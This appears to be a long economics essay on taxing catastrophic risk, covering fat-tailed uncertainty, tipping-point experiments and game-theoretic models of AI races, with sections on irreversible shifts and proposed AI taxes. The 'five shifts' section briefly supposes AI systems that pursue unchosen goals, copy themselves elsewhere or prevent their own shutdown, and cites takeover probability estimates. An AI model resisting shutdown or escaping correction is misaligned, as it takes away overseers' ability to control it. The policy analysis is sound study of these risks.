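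Uncertainty about s turns the bell curve into a distribution with a "fat tail", in which probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman thought that climate change might have such a tail. He suggested that if governments tightened their policies only gradually, there was perhaps a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and considered their crudeness part of the problem.

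Weitzman avoided the conclusion that society should spend everything it has on prevention by setting a floor below which consumption cannot fall, which makes the value of a future unit of consumption finite. He tied the floor to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. Nobody knows that amount, and the result depends heavily on it. If it is 100 times annual consumption per unit of risk, roughly the figure for an individual's own life, the floor is about 1 per cent of present consumption, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of falling to it adds about 0.1 to the value of a future unit. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1 per cent, and the same chance adds about 10.

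Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only if the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk meet particular conditions, which many uncertain situations do not. Robert Pindyck objected in 2011 that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that value has an upper limit, the expected loss is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one.

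Weitzman answered Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. In the same symposium as Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. The critics are right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. People accept small risks of death every day, so they do not place unlimited value on avoiding them. But a limit on the value of consumption serves the same purpose as Weitzman's floor, and someone still has to choose it. A regulator setting a tax on risk can be confident that the rate is finite but still not know it to within a factor of ten.

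### Why large risks cannot be assessed one at a time

Even if we knew the loss from each catastrophe, we would still not know which ones to prevent. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that it can be right not to prevent a catastrophe even when preventing it would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at the same future date, and each will halve consumption. If there were only one, people would give up 33 per cent of their consumption, both now and at that date, to prevent it. When there are two, people would give up 40 per cent to prevent one of them, because they expect the other to make them poorer and so value the consumption they would keep more highly. But they would give up only 60 per cent to prevent both.

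Suppose preventing each of the two catastrophes costs 35 per cent of consumption. Preventing either one alone is worth 40 per cent, more than it costs. But once people have agreed to prevent one, preventing the other is worth only 33 per cent of what they would have left, which is less than its cost. They do best to prevent one and accept the other.

Martin and Pindyck also applied their method to seven dangers, using figures they describe as rough. With η at 2, preventing all seven would be worth 34 per cent of consumption, whereas the values of preventing each one alone add up to 46 per cent. The best policy would prevent a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With η at 4, it would prevent a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. These lists are weak guidance because the probabilities of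 events such as nuclear terrorism are partly guesswork. But the decisions depend on one another because the costs and losses are large. This interdependence matters less for a $10 billion tax on one project, though many small measures together can have the same effect as a large one.

### Taxes and limits near a threshold

If a regulator cannot calculate a tax with confidence, it might limit the activity instead. Weitzman's "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974) gives a rule for choosing between a tax and a limit when the regulator must decide before it knows what cutting back will cost.

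In the factory town, the net private gain from one more unit was 80 − x. Suppose it is now 80 − x + θ, where θ is a change in demand, with mean zero and variance σ², that the factories can see and the regulator cannot. Let c be the rate at which this gain falls as output grows, and b the rate at which marginal damage rises. In the town, c is 1 and b is 1/3.

When demand changes by θ, the best output changes by θ/(b + c). A fixed limit does not allow output to change at all. A fixed tax lets it change by θ/c, which is too much. In each case the loss is ½(b + c) times the square of the error. Subtracting one loss from the other and averaging gives

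advantage of the tax over the limit = σ²(c − b)/(2c²).

The tax is better if c is greater than b, and the limit is better if b is greater than c. The table shows both cases when θ is equally likely to be 12 or −12. In both, the regulator chooses either a tax of 20 or a limit of 60, and marginal damage is 20 at an output of 60.

| Rise in marginal damage per unit of output | Best output | Output under the tax | Average loss from the tax | Average loss from the limit |
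|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 51 or 69 | 48 or 72 | 6 | 54 |
| 3 | 57 or 63 | 48 or 72 | 162 | 18 |

When damage rises steeply, unexpectedly high output does great harm, so controlling output matters more than controlling cost. A jump in damage at a threshold is the extreme case. Suppose marginal damage in the town is x/3 as before, but output above 65 also causes a disaster that costs 10,000. The next table compares four policies with what the regulator could achieve if it knew demand.

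| Policy | Output when demand is low | Output when demand is high | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 20 | 48 | 72 | About 5,000 |
| Limit of 60 | 60 | 60 | 49 |
| Tax of 27 | 41 | 65 | 33 |
| Tax of 20 and limit of 65 | 48 | 65 | 3 |

The ordinary tax leads to disaster half the time. A tax of 27 is just high enough to prevent disaster, but it cuts output too far when demand is low and would fail if demand rose by more than 12. The best policy uses the limit to prevent the disaster and the tax to adjust output below the limit. Kaplow and Shavell's tax schedule could achieve the same result by charging a prohibitive rate on output above 65.

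A limit works well here because the regulator knows where the threshold is. If the regulator did not know, a tax on the risk would be useful, as it was for the lake.

### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Both a tax and a limit need an authority to enforce them. Countries that share a climate have no such authority, but fear of a catastrophe might lead them to cooperate without one. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with students at the University of Magdeburg.

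Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Players first announced a group target and a personal pledge, neither binding, and then contributed. In the treatments with an uncertain threshold, a computerised spinning wheel then picked it at random from a range the players knew.

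The expected threshold was always 150 chips. What varied was the width of the range. Within it, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1 divided by the width. The contributor also gets €0.05 back, so an expensive chip is worth buying only if

15/width ≥ 1 − 0.05, which means a width of at most 15.8.

Players face an assurance game below that width and a prisoner's dilemma above it. In every version, the group would do best to contribute enough to guarantee safety.

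| Threshold | Return to a player on one more chip | Average group total | Groups' chance of avoiding catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the decisive chip | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided it | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 154 | Certain for 4 groups, 30–80% for 6 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117 | None for any group | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 113 | None for any group | 46% |
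| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77 | 7% for 1 group, none for 9 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, almost exactly where the theory predicted. Players gave more than the zero that pure self-interest would imply, but mostly not enough to change the risk.

The first and last rows come from an earlier experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), which also varied the size of the loss. When the threshold was certain but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided catastrophe. Of the two kinds of uncertainty, only uncertainty about the threshold hindered cooperation.

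An uncertain threshold makes voluntary cooperation harder, but it makes marginal incentives such as a corrective subsidy more useful. Suppose an authority paid players for the benefit that each chip brought to the other nine. With a threshold between 100 and 200, the subsidy would first make the cheap chips worth buying, bringing the group to 100. Each further chip would then be worth €0.20 to its contributor and €1.80 to the others, so the subsidy would make the €1 chips worth buying too. With a threshold known to be 150, the subsidy would also bring the group to 100, but one more chip would then do nothing to prevent the catastrophe, so players would have to coordinate to get further.

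Barrett and Dannenberg favour treaties that change countries' incentives. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that do not take part, so a country benefits from joining if enough others join. Technical standards can have the same effect, as did the rules that limited oil releases from tankers.

Better forecasts may help too, if they are precise enough. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell describe their earlier experiment, in which a warning halfway through the game narrowed the range where the tipping point might lie. Narrowing the range by 70 per cent had no effect, but narrowing it by 90 per cent more than doubled the probability of avoiding catastrophe.

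*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports an experiment with 750 people in groups of five. Some groups were warned that the threshold was harder to meet than they had thought, which raised the expected requirement from 100 tokens to 150. These groups contributed more than groups that received no warning, but no more overall than groups that had faced an uncertain threshold averaging 150 from the start. Warnings may therefore help people reach their original target but not the new one. Uncertainty alone did not significantly reduce contributions when the expected threshold was 100, so the collapse that Barrett and Dannenberg found is not universal. The paper also notes that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

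All these experiments used small sums of money, and no player risked ruin. They are good evidence about how incentives change with uncertainty, but weaker evidence about how governments would behave if they feared for their countries' survival.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify

Governments may not need to settle these disputes about valuation before spending much more on prevention. Shulman and Thornley argue this using the methods that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as any event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters to calculate a risk of at least 17 per cent over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. By this estimate, an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such an event in the next decade, roughly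 ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a set of measures, such as better detection of new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety, that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these would reduce the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies value small reductions in the risk of death by what people will pay for them, and the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses is $7 million per life saved. At that figure, the lives saved would be worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About four-fifths of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

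The calculation leaves out foreigners, smaller disasters, and the value of the generations that would never exist if humanity died out. Shulman and Thornley omit those generations deliberately, arguing that a policy giving overwhelming weight to future people would require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not require such sacrifices and, in their view, would reduce the risk of human extinction by almost as much.

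The weakest figure is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the benefits would still cover the cost if the measures reduced the risk by only 0.062 points. They consider 0.5 points more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. Martin and Pindyck's objection has little force here, because $40 billion a year is a small share of the American economy.

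This argument gives a minimum value for prevention, which is enough to approve a programme but not to set an exact tax. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1.27 trillion before discounting, then avoiding the whole catastrophe is worth $1,270 trillion to Americans alone. At that value, the tax on an added risk of 1 in 10,000 would be $127 billion instead of $10 billion. The firm worth $500 billion could still pay that. But if its project added a risk of more than about 1 in 2,500, the tax would exceed the firm's total worth, and requiring payment in advance would effectively ban the project.

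## Whether AI races cause shifts that cannot be reversed

Several companies and governments are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. A tax equal to the harm may or may not slow them, depending on whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, where each would hold back if it expected the others to. A lab may also rush because it is sure that a rival will deploy first if it waits.

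*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model in which teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. In the model, greater enmity between teams and better knowledge of one another's progress can both raise the danger. Later models include more detail about what the teams stand to win and lose, and the resulting game differs from model to model.

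### When the risk outweighs the prize

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one-half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c from catastrophe. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

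(½ − x)(A − B) > c,

and an assurance game if c is larger. The left side is what a country adds to its expected prize by accelerating alone. Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating then adds 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| A country's expected payoff | Catastrophe cost of 10 | Catastrophe cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
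| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

With a cost of 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. With a cost of 25, each does best by matching the other.

If one country accelerates, both face the whole risk. When both are accelerating, neither adds to it, so a regulator who measures the catastrophic harm that each one adds finds none. A standing tax, set at the harm a country would do by accelerating alone, works better. A tax of 25 exceeds the 16 that a country gains by accelerating when its rival does, so it ends the race. A tax of 10 makes caution the best reply to caution, but a country whose rival accelerates still gets 40 after tax by accelerating and only 34 by holding back. This tax turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and the countries may go on racing and paying it. To rule that out, the tax must exceed 16, the value of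 the prize that each country takes from the other by accelerating. A regulator concerned only with safety would not count that prize when setting the tax.

The same model can run for many rounds until AGI arrives. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 10 and caution gives a country 1 more per round in the meantime. If countries choose one pace and keep it, caution is stable only while the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below one in seven, so caution becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

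In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one of two countries a head start and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They find that both countries race if the loss from catastrophe is small compared with the gain from winning, and both pause if the loss is large enough. In between, they may face an assurance game, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. A tax at the same rate in both countries would suit this last case badly, since only the laggard needs deterring. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a pause now but that it is growing, because experts and the public have become more worried. Opinion polls are weak evidence of what governments would do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma because it assumes that states care more about relative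 capability than about absolute safety.

Labs that would prefer to stop together still need to know when the others have stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose development work could trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent if its rival stood still. The firm would continue if that month carried a 2 per cent risk of disaster, but at 4 per cent it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

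If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends no later than when the risk exceeds the gain. A firm that stops then knows that its rival will notice and also prefer to stop. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, both can rationally race until disaster strikes. They do so in every equilibrium if each is not confident enough that the other is rational. Faster detection can make matters worse at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never restart. Real labs can restart, so stopping reassures a rival less.

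### Taxing the hazard but not the prize

Labs that race impose risk on one another and also reduce one another's chance of winning. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these two effects in a model of three labs. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable.

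| What the labs take into account | Computing spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the risk they add, and the prize for speed | 50% | 75% |
| All the risk they add, and the prize for speed | 3.1% | 33% |
| A third of the risk they add, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule that maximises their joint payoff | 0.06% | 6% |

A charge equal to the risk a lab imposes on its rivals would move the labs from the first row to the second, although Gan does not describe it as a tax. It would cut the risk by 42 percentage points, compared with 69 under the common rule. Unlike in the two-country model, each lab adds its own risk even when the others are racing, so the measured harm does not vanish. But the labs would still compete for the prize. When Gan sets the risk of an unrestrained race at 25 per cent instead of 75, the same charge lowers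 it to about 8 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under the common rule.

These figures describe a scenario. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model includes only the labs' own losses in a catastrophe. A tax that covered the public's losses would be higher and would slow the labs further.

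### Tan's suicide region

A larger catastrophe need not restrain anyone, according to Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players compete to deploy AGI first. The leader pays a sunk cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the players share its value V, with a fraction S going to the follower. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

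leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The player deploys once V passes the pre-emption threshold, I/((1 − 2S)π). The leader expects to gain from deploying only if V passes the survival threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

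Suppose that I is 8, π is 0.8 and the winner takes everything, so S is zero.

| Lowest value of AGI at which | D = 400 | D = 800 |
|---|---|---|
| A player would rather lead than follow | 10 | 10 |
| The leader expects a gain | 110 | 210 |
| The two players together expect a gain | 210 | 410 |

Doubling the damage from a catastrophe (D) widens the range in which the players deploy at a loss, but doesn't change the point at which they deploy. If D is 400 and AGI is worth 50, the leader expects to lose 48 and the follower 80. Each would therefore rather lead than follow, although neither would lose anything if both held back.

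The race also removes the benefit of waiting. In Tan's model, the probability that AGI is safe rises with research time τ as π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If a year of research brings π to 0.8, a second year brings it to 0.96. With D at 400 and V at 50, the leader would then expect to gain 24 and the follower to lose 16. A player with an even chance of leading or following would therefore expect to gain 4, so both players would do better to wait the extra year. A player who waits alone gets none of this benefit, just as a developer who leaves a wetland untouched preserves nothing if a rival builds on it. However, Tan's thresholds compare payoffs at the moment of deployment, and Tan does not use the model to work out the best time to deploy.

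The conclusion depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if this player does not. Tan defends it as a description of a race already under way, in contrast to the choice Abraham and colleagues model, which comes before a race begins. Suppose instead that the player thinks the rival will deploy with probability q. Waiting then costs (1 − π)Dq on average when S is zero, and the player should deploy only if

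q > 1 − (πV − I)/((1 − π)D).

With AGI worth 50, this is 60 per cent if D is 400 and 80 per cent if D is 800. A larger catastrophe therefore favours restraint if the rival might also hold back. Pre-emption in Tan's model is an assurance game in which each player already expects the other not to hold back.

The result also depends on the assumption that the winner takes all the value. If the follower received a quarter of it, the pre-emption threshold would double from 10 to 20, and if it received half, no player would deploy merely to avoid coming second. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, corrects Tan's condition for the suicide region to exist to (1 − π)D > IS/(1 − 2S). With a follower's share (S) of 10 per cent and D at 400, the region disappears only when AGI is at least 99.75 per cent likely to be safe. If the follower receives nothing,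 the region exists as long as any risk remains.

A player who thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's has more reason to hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". If D is 400 and the player thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 78 per cent chance, it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. If D were 800, a difference of one percentage point would be enough. Both players can believe that their own AGI is safer, but at least one of them must then be wrong.

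An ordinary corrective charge would make the leader pay for the other player's loss, D. In Tan's model, that raises the pre-emption threshold only to 110 when D is 400. The leader still ignores its own loss, because it would have suffered that loss as a follower too. A liability of 2D is needed to raise the threshold to 210, where the players gain jointly. Tan concedes that no company or state could post such a sum for a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller deposits would still deter unsafe deployment. If the players shared the prize instead, the follower would have to receive about 48 per cent of it to reach the same threshold.

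Tan expects verification of each side's progress to calm the race early on, but to make the side that is behind sprint when it learns that its rival is about to finish. The model also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because it would change only the players' estimate of D. That prediction depends on the same certainty about the rival. If a disaster frightened both sides, and each saw that the other was frightened, it could lower q as well.

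Nobody has the authority to impose these charges on every country. Kapelko therefore proposes a voluntary broker that would arrange cooperation between labs and charge them for the damage that faster progress is expected to do. The broker would spend the money on safety research. The scheme could close the suicide region in time if second place is worth something, but it would backfire if the research also made AI more capable.

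### Five shifts that might last

An AI race can do lasting damage without ending in catastrophe if it changes something that a later tax cannot reverse. Five possible changes of this kind differ in what would prevent a tax from reversing them.

| Shift | Main obstacle to reversal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a model | Nobody can recall the copies | Direct experience |
| Sunk infrastructure | The owner has already paid for it | Good for power plants, modelled for AI |
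| Dependence on AI | Everyone would have to go back together | Mostly theoretical |
| Entrenched power | Those who could reverse it do not want to | An argument about what is possible |
| Loss of control | In the worst case, nobody is able to act | Estimates that differ greatly |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. Publication is irreversible in the strict sense, because the company can no longer correct a flaw in every copy, as it could if it alone hosted the model. A tax on dangerous releases can therefore work only before the weights are published. Racing adds to the pressure to publish, because a lab that trails its rivals can attract users by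 giving its model away. The consequences may still fade as better models replace the old one and people learn to defend against its misuse. Full openness could even weaken the race. In Gan's model, labs that publish every finding immediately slow to the pace they would set if they coordinated, because none of them can get ahead. Actual releases, however, come late and leave much out.

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's total. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, report that some utilities have met growing demand by delaying the closure of coal and gas plants or building new gas plants. In their model, a policymaker first builds renewable capacity and a developer then chooses how capable to make its AI. If the market value of capability rises at least as fast as the energy it requires, the developer builds AI at the frontier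 of capability, even when some of the power comes from fossil fuels. Worse climate damage can strengthen this incentive, because AI helps people adapt. The model covers a single period, so it explains why fossil power might persist but not how hard it would be to remove later.

Sunk costs make equipment more expensive to remove once it is built. Suppose a unit of gas power costs 30 in construction and 20 in fuel, and a unit of clean power costs 55. Before anyone builds the gas plant, a tax just above 5 makes clean power cheaper. Once the plant exists, its owner will run it unless the tax exceeds 35. A government could still charge that much or buy the plant out, so the obstacle is money. AI chips pose less of a problem than power plants because they become obsolete within a few years.

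Dependence on AI could be harder to undo. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, institutions might drift away from human interests without any AI system seizing power. Competition would drive each step, because a firm that kept its human staff might lose to rivals that replaced theirs, and a state that limited AI might fall behind its neighbours. A firm or state that reversed course alone would be at a disadvantage, like a Southern railway that returned to the 5-foot gauge after the others had converted.

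Everyone could in principle switch back together, as Sweden did when it changed its driving side. But this would require skills that people might no longer have, and political influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. A tax on each firm's use of AI would not cover much of this harm, because one more firm's adoption barely affects whether a state still needs its citizens. States that live on oil revenue are partly similar, since they need little from taxpayers. Nobody has yet observed the whole process with AI, so the argument relies on reasoning about how it would work.

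Power might become entrenched more deliberately. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, points out that digital systems can copy information and correct errors in it almost without limit. A regime could store an exact statement of its goals and have AI systems carry them out. Past regimes have fallen when a leader died, successors changed course or soldiers refused orders, and such systems could remove these weaknesses. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, provided that no outside rival could disrupt it. Their conclusion concerns what AGI might make possible, not how likely it is. William MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), sees several routes by which decisions made this century could have lasting effects, including a global concentration of power and early claims to resources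 in space. The winner of an AI race might gain enough of a lead to stop others from competing, and no corrective tax could undo that if the winner also controlled the tax authority.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals that people did not choose, and people cannot correct the systems. Some cases would be reversible, because a company can shut down a disobedient system on its own servers if it notices in time and the system has not copied itself elsewhere. If the system could prevent its own shutdown, or if it killed everyone, nothing would restore the earlier state.

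The probability of this shift is very uncertain. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 per cent, and a forecasting group that puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25 per cent. The 75 per cent figure applies only to a race at full speed. These estimates answer different questions, so they do not form a simple range. In most of the models, racing increases the danger because it leaves less time for safety research. A mistake in the tax would also do more harm here than for any other shift, and policymakers would learn least from it.

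### A tax that comes late

Whether a late tax can undo a concentration of wealth depends on what it taxes. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) simulates an economy in which AI and robots gradually take over work. Wossnig measures wealth inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone owns the same amount and approaches one if a single person owns everything. With no redistribution, the coefficient settles at about 0.63. A wealth tax brings it to about 0.15, even though some of the rich hide money or move it abroad. An income tax that pays for a universal basic income leaves it close to 0.63.

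This difference matters more the longer a government waits. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and one group's wealth grows 5 per cent a year faster. That group will have 1.6 times as much after ten years and 2.7 times as much after twenty. A tax on income that equalised their growth would hold the ratio at whatever level it had reached, and only a tax on the wealth itself would lower it.

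Waiting may also let wealth pass to foreign owners, whom a wealth tax on residents cannot reach. In a country that imports its AI, such as the United Kingdom in the simulation, these owners collect licence fees and gradually buy up capital. Their share approaches about 70 per cent of the capital stock if AI fees stay at an eighth of output, and almost all of it if the fees grow as automation spreads. Wossnig finds that a levy on AI revenue where it arises can reach them, and that the loss from waiting is larger when the fees are growing.

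These results are comparisons within one model, and Wossnig says they are not forecasts. In the model, the economy always produces at full capacity, so the taxes cannot cause a recession, and shares always trade at book value instead of at a price based on expected earnings. AI companies do not race one another, so the simulation covers the shift in ownership that a race might speed up but not the race itself. The inequality it describes can be reversed as long as some government has the power and the will to tax wealth.

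### What labs and governments reversed in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). A government can therefore remove a leading model from use, and a company can bring it back within three weeks. Both were possible because Anthropic ran the models itself and had not published their weights.

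OpenAI voluntarily dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This is evidence against the idea that a lab in a race will deploy whatever it has. Fudenberg and Koh would want rivals to see such restraint, though it was only a pause, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

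Neither case tests shifts that would be harder to reverse. Withdrawing a model for nineteen days does not show that firms could do without AI after years of relying on it, or that anyone could regain control of a system that resisted.

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are only months behind the leading closed ones. Withdrawing a closed model therefore keeps its abilities from the public for months at most, unless the developers of open models also hold back. But the small gap is also a reason to doubt Tan's assumption that the winner takes everything. In Gan's model, a lab six months ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 44 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level. A short lead would be worth far more if AI soon began to improve itself very quickly.

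### The case for gradual and correctable change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the AI race has no single finishing line. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption is usually slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned buildings and production lines around them. Hospitals, banks and courts adopt new tools even more slowly because mistakes have serious consequences and regulators demand evidence.

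If this is right, even a sudden advance in the laboratory comes into use in stages. Each stage reveals faults while few people depend on the system, and gives companies and regulators time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control an AI system without giving it perfect goals. Users can limit its access, monitor it, require human approval and keep other systems able to stop it, much as they do with fallible employees and machines. A capable system gains power only if people grant it, and they have reasons to refuse when the system is unreliable.

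Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can erode safety, but regard this as a familiar problem that varies by industry. Self-driving car companies with poor safety records, for example, have lost ground to more careful ones. Where careless companies don't lose business, regulators can penalize them. They would therefore invest in resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of failure. They warn that restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies. On this view, restrictions meant to prevent an irreversible shift could themselves cause one.

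This argument is strong for dependence and infrastructure, where change comes through millions of separate purchases and a regulator can observe the results. A tax can work there much as it did in the factory town. The argument is weaker for published weights, because a criminal does not need a hospital's approval to use a model, although better defences would still limit the damage. Slow adoption by businesses also does not prevent a government or company that already has power from using AI to keep it.

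The argument is most doubtful when applied to the labs themselves, which can use their own AI to build the next model without waiting for customers or regulators. Gan's scenario for this stage assumes that three-quarters of the danger in an 18-month race falls in the last three months, when AI is advancing fastest. A regulator who raised the tax only as harm appeared would then see a fairly good safety record for the first fifteen months. Gan did not measure this timing, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress would accelerate in this way. If the timing is roughly right, regulators would have to impose the tax before they had seen enough harm to justify it.

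## What taxes, liability and limits on pace can do about AI risk

A regulator who wants to act before AI does visible harm can tax AI, make developers pay for accidents, require tests before release, or limit how fast developers build new systems. The table compares what each instrument can do about harm that grows steadily with use, labs' choice between racing and holding back, and irreversible harm.

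| Instrument | Harm that grows with use | Racing or holding back | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI use | Good fit where use is easy to measure | Misses work that labs do in private | Can pay for prevention |
| Tax on AI chips | Rough fit | Ends a race only at a high rate | Can pay for prevention, and applies before training |
| Liability | Good fit where victims can prove the cause | Weak if a lab is sure its system is safe | Weak, unless courts also charge for near misses |
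| Testing before release | Good fit | Delays the reward for finishing first | Works if the test itself is safe |
| Limits on pace | Crude | Strong if they bind every competitor | Strong if they apply before the dangerous step |

### What a tax on AI would charge for

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three purposes of a tax on AI: discouraging harm, compensating the people AI makes worse off, and paying for oversight. Only the first is Pigouvian, and each calls for taxing something different.

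Of AI's harms, those from electricity use are most like Pigou's factory smoke. Data centres can raise local power prices and strain the grid, the harm grows with consumption, and meters already record that consumption. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A uniform rate would still be wrong in many places because the harm from using a resource varies by location. A litre of cooling water, for instance, does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one.

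Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for research into a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies already bill many customers by the token. Under a 10 per cent tax, a company that charged $1 for an answer would owe 10 cents to the country where the customer was, even if its computers were elsewhere. The proposal addresses economic risks: falling revenue from taxes on wages, lower living standards, citizens' loss of influence over the state, and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. It does not put a price on the risk that someone uses AI to build a weapon or that people lose control of AI.

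Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. But a firm that replaces workers with AI usually buys the AI from another business, so the tax would give it little reason to keep those workers. The tax might replace some lost revenue without slowing job losses.

A token tax would also be hard to collect, because only the AI company sees exactly how many tokens its model produces. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud computing firms check the count from outside, charge a standard rate if the check fails, and inspect the model itself as a last resort. They concede that researchers have not yet solved the first two steps. A company that runs its own copy of a freely available model also buys no tokens from anyone.

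Faivre and Cen point out that a token tax does not cover most of the work of training new models. It might even encourage that work. Suppose a lab can earn 100 by renting a group of chips to customers, or use them for its own research, which it values at 95. A 10 per cent token tax that it cannot pass on to customers reduces its rental income to 90, so the lab uses the chips for research instead.

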